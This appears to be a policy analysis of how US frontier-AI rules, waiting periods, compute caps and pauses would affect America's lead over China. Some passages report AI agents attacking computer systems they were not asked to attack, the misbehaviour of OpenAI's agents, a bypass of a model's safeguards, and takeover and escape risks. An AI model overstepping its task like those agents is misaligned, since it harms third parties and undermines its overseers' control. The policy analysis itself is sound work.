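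Krishnan doesn't measure how much Facebook's lawyers slow it down, and the lawyers deal with far more than product safety. The point about hiring is also uncertain. One reader replied that nearly all the strong researchers they knew wanted to build AI with some care, and that many had moved to Anthropic.

Still, the objection describes a loss that Alexander's calculation could leave out. If a rule slows all of a company's research by 2.5 percent, the company loses about nine days a year. At 10 percent it loses 37 days a year, and with 30 percent spillover its lead shrinks by 26 days a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would last about seven years. With the same slowdown but little spillover, a three-month lead would last less than three years.

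Krishnan also worries that regulation tends only to grow, as it did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the September 11 attacks. The record for frontier AI is mixed. Illinois adopted audits less than a year after California dropped them, but New York removed them from its law and the White House shortened its testing period.

A third disagreement is about China's strategy. Alexander thinks China is content to follow in models and compete in applications, so a slightly smaller American lead in models would matter little. Krishnan replies that China already leads in industries such as electric cars and solar panels, that the head of DeepSeek believes in superintelligence, and that Beijing can redirect money quickly. If Krishnan is right, each lost day matters more, but the number of days lost to the rules stays the same. Krishnan also grants that most of the rules proposed so far do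 not yet seem likely to make the United States "the Brussels of AI."

### Evidence from companies now complying

Companies subject to SB 53 can put the required disclosures in the reports they already publish with new models. CSIS notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to let the US government test models before release. SB 53 therefore probably adds little to these companies' costs. Other companies would have more to do if a law required thorough testing. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, found in 2025 that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangers such as bioterrorism.

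Progress has not visibly slowed since SB 53 took effect. In October 2025 the best AI model completed 2.5 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real remote work. By early July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 16.1 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Progress might have been faster without the law, but a severe slowdown would be hard to reconcile with these scores. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing the time between the end of each model's training and its release.

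### Many small rules

Alexander worries about a case in which ten rules each raise training costs by 10 percent. Together they would multiply costs by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, and cause a delay of 216 days. With 30 percent spillover, that delay would shorten a six-month lead by about five months. If each rule raised costs by 1 percent instead, the delay would be only 23 days.

The number of rules is therefore of little use without knowing what they cost the companies that train frontier models. *The high price of regulating AI*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, counts roughly 100 state AI measures enacted in one year. It argues that companies must either build the strictest rules into every product or sell different versions in different states. That worry is reasonable for a company that sells an app nationwide, but many state laws don't affect training. Krishnan's examples include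 a Washington State law on deepfakes and a Utah law about chatbots disclosing that they are AI.

A second law also costs companies less if it has the same requirements as the first. New York's original bill differed from SB 53 in its definitions, duties and penalties, but an amendment in March 2026 removed most of the differences. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this the "Sacramento Effect." A company can now write one framework for both states, though it still has to meet two reporting deadlines and register in New York.

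Congress could reduce or add to the duplication. One federal bill, GAAIA, would require disclosures similar to California's and set up a system of independent auditors, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Companies would have fewer rules to follow if such a law replaced the state laws, but they might have to pay for two audits if it left them in place.

### Delayed releases

The clearest delays of 2026 came from federal officials, not disclosure laws. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the government barred non-US citizens from using it. Someone had found a way around the safeguards meant to stop the model from searching for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Later in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Chief executive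 Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)).

Both companies then asked for a consistent process. A testing rule with a fixed deadline might therefore cause less delay than officials who intervene case by case.

The August framework for the voluntary program has not yet provided that clarity, and the government had not published it by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones. Some people think this exclusion will help companies that are catching up. Others expect customers to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

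A 30-day release delay would affect sales more than research. Kimi K3.1 Pro was between 52 and 93 days behind the best public American models, depending on the dates used, so delaying every American release by a month would remove a large part of that gap. But Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to copy new American models. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using almost 29 million exchanges with Claude to extract its abilities.

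Research inside an American company can normally continue while the public waits. The August framework may restrict this, because Nolan reports that it limits employees' access to a model during the review. Suppose the new model would let a company do research m times as fast as its previous model does. If nobody could use the new model for 30 days, the company would lose:

Days lost = 30 × (1 − 1/m)

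With a 20 percent gain in speed, m is 1.2 and the company loses five days. With four such reviews a year, it would lose 20 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 15 days per review. These figures are upper limits, since the framework reportedly limits access without banning it and companies can decline to take part. But the loss would grow as AI does more of the research, even if the review stayed the same length.

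### Rules for businesses that use AI

Alexander considers Colorado's 2024 AI Act a better example of a rule that could help China. Organizations that use AI to make decisions would have to check for discrimination every year, tell the people affected, and let them appeal. Alexander thinks these requirements might keep some users from ever adopting AI.

If Colorado's checks cost about as much as the $6,768 that California's economists estimated for a privacy risk assessment, a shop that saves $5,000 a year with an AI hiring tool would stop using it. A hospital chain that saves $5 million would hardly notice the expense. The formula for training costs cannot measure the shop's loss, because the best American model would be just as good as before.

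The shop would not become a customer of a Chinese AI company, since the same duties would apply if it used a Chinese model. China would gain only if slower adoption made American businesses less productive than their Chinese competitors. That could happen over several years, and Krishnan is right that a lead in models would not prevent it. The size of the effect is unknown. The predictions about the law were made before anyone had experience with it. It was not due to take effect until June 2026, and legislators could still revise it before then, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations*. In any case, repealing SB 53 would not help the shop.

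### Products withheld from Europe

Several companies have launched AI products later in Europe than in the United States. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans in March 2023 and to people in the EU that July. Apple's AI features reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones about five months later. Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024 and released a limited version the following March. It also withheld some image-interpreting models from Europe.

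These delays show that regulation can keep useful products from customers for months, but they are poor evidence about safety testing. Google and Meta were dealing with privacy regulators. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, after all these launches, though companies may have been more cautious because they knew the law was coming.

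European users lost more from the delays than the American companies did. Chinese companies had no obvious opportunity, because European privacy law covers them too, and Italy ordered a block on DeepSeek's app in January 2025. American companies would not necessarily hold products back in response to similar rules at home. A company can do without European customers for a few months while it earns money in the United States, but it has a much stronger reason to comply quickly in its main market.

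An American order, not a European law, cut Europeans off from Fable 5 in June 2026. Incidents like this may give foreign customers a reason to want a supplier that the US government cannot block.

### What the regulated side could gain

A safety rule can also protect a lead. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased model weights, and the measures that stop an AI system from escaping a data center can also keep spies out. If theft of a model's weights would erase a six-month lead, reducing the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point would save an average of 1.8 days of lead a year. That is slightly more than the one-time loss of 1.6 days from a 1 percent rise in training costs.

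It isn't clear that SB 53 reduces the risk by that much. The law makes a company follow its own security plan but sets no minimum standard for the plan. Krishnan adds that companies already guard weights worth billions of dollars and that theft does not seem to be driving Chinese progress.

Rules might also prevent a harsher reaction later. A single failure of Fable 5's safeguards made the model unavailable for 19 days. Anthropic could have avoided that suspension if better testing had found the weakness before release. A serious accident could lead to a much longer suspension. The Center for AI Policy argues that testing would also increase public trust and so speed up adoption, which is plausible but hard to measure. Its stronger point is that the government can arrange to use a model before the public does, so a delay in public release need not delay military use.

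### Answers to the six questions

| Question | State disclosure and audit laws | Federal testing program | Colorado's rules for AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the rule bind only one side? | Mostly. Chinese developers are not exempt, but few if any meet the thresholds. | Mostly. It is voluntary and appears to leave out open-weight models. | Not in Colorado, where Chinese AI gets no exemption. Businesses in China are free of it. |
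| 2. How large is the cost or delay? | Probably 1 to 4 percent of training costs, or two to nine days. | Up to 30 days for a release, and less for research. | Small for large users, but possibly more than AI saves a small one. |
| 3. Can customers or activity move? | Customers can switch, but the laws give them little reason to. Moving a headquarters would not free a company that still serves those states. | Customers can switch while they wait for a release. | Small businesses can stop using AI. |
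| 4. Is the rival close enough, and able? | Close, at three to nine months, but short of chips. | Yes for ordinary customers, less so for cybersecurity. | Yes. China is strong in applying AI to industry. |
| 5. Will the rival adopt rules too? | China already tests models, but mainly for political content. | The same. | China has its own rules for some uses of AI. |
| 6. Is the rule large beside other causes? | No. Access to chips matters far more. | Probably not, unless reviews get longer or keep researchers from using new models. | Unclear. |

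The United States could still lose its lead if the state laws slowed research much more than their direct costs suggest. With 30 percent spillover, the laws would have to slow American research by about 36 percent to erase a six-month lead within two years. With a three-month lead and 10 percent spillover, a slowdown of about 14 percent would be enough. Someone who expects SB 53 to let China catch up should be able to say which of its duties would slow research that much.

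## Waiting periods, compute limits and pauses for frontier AI

Disclosure and audit laws slow AI development only as a side effect, but in the autumn of 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed slowing it on purpose. Supporters of a rule meant to slow development have to show that the United States can spare the time, or that China would lose time too. They can't defend the rule by showing that it causes almost no delay, because it would then fail at its own goal.

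### Amodei's proposals

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI models had begun to speed up the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with the same faults could take over computers across the internet. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

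The September plan had three steps, none of which involved halting training. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries to the extent that anyone could verify it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turns the plan into an outline for a law. The law would require evaluators inside each company, risk assessments, testing and audits. It would also include a "speed limit" on self-improvement and broader measures to control the pace. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable,"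 partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, as an experiment. It also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), no safety incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if its security is not good enough by January. Amodei said the delay had let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

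If only Anthropic observes a waiting period, it can fall behind its competitors, but the national lead barely changes as long as another American company stays at the frontier. A law that made every American frontier company wait could affect that lead more.

Such a law would need to define when the waiting period starts and which models it covers. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a company send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint, or saved version of a model. The company could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait was over. Each new version would be compared with the last model that completed its wait, to stop companies from avoiding the rule through many small improvements. Training could continue during the wait. Blocking it too would give companies a reason to test fewer checkpoints,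 and better methods would accumulate and cause a jump in ability when training resumed.

### How long the delays would be

Most of the published estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, or from other people using its model. The model simulates AI research in which AI does a growing share of the work. It treats a waiting period as a lag, since companies have to do their research with an older AI system. Lifland, who works at the group, estimated the delay to two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

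| Length of the wait | AI that can fully automate AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The two sets of figures are consistent, but they rely on the same model, so their agreement is weak support for either. Lifland also assumed that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so it would probably cause less delay.

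Changing the model's assumptions can shift its forecast more than adding a waiting period does. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) includes a variant in which AI is slow to learn which research will prove valuable outside the laboratory, because that is hard to measure. In this variant, without any waiting period, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work arrives in February 2029. The date moves to June 2027 if AI learns to make this judgment as quickly as the AI Futures Project assumes. That 20-month difference is about five times the delay from a 60-day wait.

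### Why one delay costs less than a repeated wait

Anthropic's six-week training delay is three times as long as its 14-day wait, but Lifland estimates that it would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days. During the delay, researchers can keep testing ideas on the models they have and apply what they learn to the training run. They can also use the run's chips for other experiments. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the postponement, but even one several times as long would be short.

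A waiting period applies to each new model in turn and keeps the company from using that model to speed up its research. By the formula used for federal reviews, a wait of w days delays a company by w × (1 − 1/m) days per model, where m is the speed of research with the new model relative to the old one. With a 60-day wait, the company loses 10 days if the new model speeds up research by 20 percent and 30 days if it doubles the speed. A total delay of 126 days would take about 13 models of the first kind or a little over four of the second.

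The formula also shows why waiting periods delay progress by less than their total length. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplied 14 days by six generations of models to get 84 days, on the generous assumption that research stops completely during each wait. Gould and Bostock's figure is 37 days, less than half of that, because researchers keep working with the last model they were allowed to use, which is only slightly worse.

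If AI barely speeds up research, m is close to 1 and the wait sacrifices almost no progress, so a skeptic about self-improvement has little reason to fear that it will let China catch up. If AI speeds up research a great deal, the wait sacrifices more, but that is also when Amodei and others think the danger is greatest. The Straits Times reports that METR, the evaluators now working inside Anthropic, found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That figure compares AI's help with no AI at all, so the gain from any single new model is presumably smaller.

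A one-off delay can also come at the wrong time. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that pausing and restarting before the most dangerous period begins may not lengthen that period and may even shorten it. The essay argues instead for limits that a government can tighten or loosen as it learns more.

### Limits on compute for research

A cap on compute slows research directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. The company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals after an independent auditor checked them. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the rapid, AI-driven phase of progress by a year.

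The formula for turning costs into days can be used to check that estimate. In one of Larsen and Dean's illustrations, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research. Capping that share at 15 percent would cut the compute for this research by a factor of 4.3. If the company's compute grows fivefold a year, it makes up the shortfall in ln(4.3)/ln(5) years, or about 11 months. The AI Futures Project's model assumes slower growth, about 2.8-fold a year, which gives 17 months. These calculations leave out AI's own contribution to research, but they suggest that a year is plausible.

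A limit on how fast compute grows would delay AI progress more with each year it stayed in place. In the simple theoretical model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete. Under such a limit, progress would be one year behind its normal pace after two years and two years behind after four. The model doesn't account for the possibility that AI speeds up its own development without more compute.

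*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) concludes that a cap on AI R&D compute is about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, because it slows research immediately. A waiting period has more effect later, as AI takes over the research. Combining the two would be best, if it were politically possible.

The compute that a cap frees can go to customers or to safety research. If it goes to customers, American companies might sell more AI even as their research slowed and they lost some of their lead. A company could also give up sales and keep its lead. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) modeled a company that moves compute from customers to safety research without cutting capabilities research, so new abilities arrive on the same dates as before. In a case where full-speed development has a 75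 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, this reduced the chance to 51 percent, within one point of the best tested rule that also cut capabilities research.

Gan's result depends on how much extra compute would help safety research, which nobody knows. If safety research needs time more than chips, moving compute to it from customers won't replace a slowdown. But people who fear losing the lead and people who fear an accident could both support moving the compute, since doing so doesn't slow capabilities research.

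### What a wait would do to the lead

Take two values for the American lead: 91 days, the cautious estimate of three months, and 198 days, or six and a half months, the middle of the range for cybersecurity. Suppose that China adopts no similar rule. With a 60-day wait, the lead formula gives:

Remaining lead = lead − 126 × (1 − s)

If none of the delay spills over to China, a 91-day lead becomes a 35-day deficit, and a 198-day lead shrinks to 72 days. If half of it does, leads of 28 and 135 days remain. The table adds the 14-day wait and the compute cap, which it treats as a 365-day delay. Negative numbers mean China is ahead.

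| Rule and starting lead | No spillover | 30% spillover | 50% spillover | Spillover needed to stay ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, 91 days | 54 | 65 | 73 | None |
| 14-day wait, 198 days | 161 | 172 | 180 | None |
| 60-day wait, 91 days | −35 | 3 | 28 | More than 28% |
| 60-day wait, 198 days | 72 | 110 | 135 | None |
| 15% compute cap, 91 days | −274 | −165 | −92 | More than 75% |
| 15% compute cap, 198 days | −167 | −58 | 16 | More than 46% |

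The threshold is 1 − 91/126, or about 28 percent. My best guess for the spillover share would be almost exactly the same, so the 60-day wait is a close call if the lead is only three months.

The calculation compares a 126-day delay to superintelligence with gaps of 91 and 198 days between today's models. This assumes that Chinese companies would reach superintelligence exactly 91 or 198 days after American companies would have without the rule. Chinese companies have much less compute, so they would probably take longer. Suppose a leading American lab needs a year to get from today's best models to superintelligence. At Parrack's ratio of research speeds, 1.9 to 1, a Chinese lab starting from the same models would need almost 23 months. A three-month lead today would grow to nearly 14 months, and a 60-day wait would cut that to about ten months.

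That example is too favorable if Chinese companies keep up by copying American work, as they partly do now, but then slowing American companies would slow the Chinese ones too. The 35-day deficit would therefore occur only if China kept pace with far fewer chips and little help from American models. It could do so with unusually good methods of its own or by obtaining more chips.

Changing the rule's design could also reduce the spillover. Amodei's waiting period stops a company from using its new model for research, but not from selling it. A Chinese company that got access could use the model in its own research while the American company that built it was still waiting. A waiting period that also covered public release would prevent this but would delay sales.

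A waiting period also becomes riskier once it is longer than the US lead over China. With a 60-day wait and a 91-day lead, American researchers would still be using better AI than their Chinese competitors. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a wait of perhaps nine months. If China is six months behind, that wait would leave American researchers working with older and weaker models than the best Chinese ones, and their main remaining advantage would be compute.

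### The case that America can afford to slow down

In an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down because it leads by only months in models but by years in compute, so it would still have the chips to speed up again.

Parrack gives an example to show what the American advantage in compute would allow. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and China puts half of its unit into research. An American company could match that with half a unit, leaving the country 8.5 units to run AI for businesses and the military. China would have half a unit left for those uses, so the ratio would be 17 to 1. If three American companies each matched China's research, the ratio would still be 15 to 1.

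Slowing down would also give companies time to protect their models from theft. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents, which suggests that companies working at full speed do not always control their systems.

Parrack lists three weak points in the argument: China could pool its compute in a single project while American companies keep competing with each other, export controls could fail, or the United States could lose its lead by accident. If three equal Chinese labs combined their compute, a leading American lab's advantage would fall from 3.5 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. The national advantage of 9 to 1 would then help little in the race for the best model unless American companies pooled their compute too.

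Amodei also thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he wants to protect that advantage with tighter controls. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, all of which concern chips. In the lead formula, anything that delays China adds to the remaining lead, just as China's own rules do. With 30 percent spillover, chip controls would have to slow China by 88 days to fully offset a 60-day wait.

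### A long pause by one country

The AI Futures Project doubts that a few months would be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei's proposals would not even provide the extra year or two he hoped for in September.

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if only American companies paused, because much of its progress comes from copying their models and methods. In the lead formula, China catches up after L/(1 − s) months, where L is the lead in months and s is the spillover share. A catch-up time of 12 months implies a spillover share of 67 percent for a four-month lead and 33 percent for an eight-month lead. Most of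 the evidence supports lower shares than these. With a six-month lead and 30 percent spillover, China would catch up in 8.6 months.

People who call a slowdown a gift to China have a good case against a long national pause. On the middle estimates, China would be 2.4 months ahead after a 12-month pause, so House Speaker Mike Johnson's warning about a moratorium would come true. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also calls it a blunder to halt and later resume from a worse position, although he treats controlling the pace of AI as a different and more reasonable idea. The warning is wrong for a 14-day wait, which leaves the United States ahead in every case in the table.

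The AI Futures Project agrees that the United States should not let China win. Lifland would pause as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

A plan to pause until the lead is nearly gone requires someone to notice in time that it is running out, which is hard when estimates of the gap differ by many months. Restarting also takes time, since companies would need to train new models before they moved forward again. A government that planned to use up all but one month of its lead could easily end up with none. A safer plan would keep some research going during the pause and end it well before the calculated limit.

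How much lead is worth giving up depends mostly on the danger. The AI Futures Project supposes, as an example, that full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending with AI permanently in control, and that careful regulation could reduce this to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead. Anyone who accepts those numbers should be willing to give up most of the lead. Someone who puts the danger at 1 percent would give up much less, even if they agreed on every date.

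Häggström wants Anthropic to stop on its own, whatever its competitors do, and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it. People worried about AI disagree about this proposal, called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"), and Scott Alexander has argued against it. If Anthropic stopped, its American competitors would gain first, so the American lead might shrink very little. But dangerous AI might be delayed just as little unless Anthropic's example persuaded others to stop.

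### A pause that both countries observe

If China and the United States paused for the same length of time, the gap between them would stay the same. The AI Futures Project thinks an agreement to do this could provide years, possibly decades, of extra time. A pause of that length would give safety researchers far more time than any American rule could without ending the American lead.

The agreement would have to be hard to cheat on. If hidden data centers let China continue research at a tenth of its normal speed during a two-year pause, it would gain about 2.4 months. At a quarter of normal speed, it would gain six months, enough to erase a moderate American lead. Inspectors could therefore miss a small amount of compute without disaster, but the amount they could miss shrinks as the pause gets longer.

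Scientists detected banned CFCs from distant monitoring stations, but nobody can detect a hidden training run that way. The AI Futures Project suggests devices that monitor the connections between chips, and equipment that lets a data center run existing models but not train new ones. Neither is ready for use between hostile governments. Without them, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips at first, which would cut off customers as well as researchers.

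A long pause is also dangerous if companies keep building data centers, because the unused compute would make AI progress extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. The United States currently has more chips than China and would gain most from a collapse, which gives China a reason to distrust the deal. China would also be agreeing to stay behind. Senior Chinese advisers have already rejected a slowdown, so the United States might have to offer something in return, perhaps access to chips for running existing models.

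### Answers to the six questions

| Question | Short national wait | Long national pause | Verified joint pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the rule bind only one side? | Yes, if only American law requires it. | Yes. | No, as long as verification works. |
| 2. How large is the cost or delay? | 37 days for a 14-day wait and about four months for a 60-day one, if the model is right. | A year or more. | Years, but for both countries. |
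| 3. Can customers or activity move? | Customers can still buy new models unless the wait covers release. | Researchers and customers have a growing reason to go elsewhere. | Work could move to hidden data centers or countries outside the deal. |
| 4. Is the rival close enough, and able? | Only if the lead is about three months and little of the delay spills over. | Probably. China might catch up in 9 to 12 months. | Only by cheating on a large scale. |
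| 5. Will the rival adopt rules or slow down too? | It is unlikely to copy the rule, but would lose some time. | It would slow down somewhat, and less as it caught up. | Yes, by agreement. |
| 6. Is the rule large beside other causes? | Probably smaller than the effect of compute. | Yes. It could decide who leads. | Large for the pace of AI, small for the gap. |

Anthropic's 14-day experiment could greatly improve the estimates for a short wait if the company recorded how quickly its researchers work in the last days before they get a new model and in the first weeks afterward. If they worked 1.5 times as fast with the new model, a 60-day wait would set research back about 20 days per model. If they worked only 5 percent faster, the delay would be about three days, and Congress could require a much longer wait before the lead was at risk.
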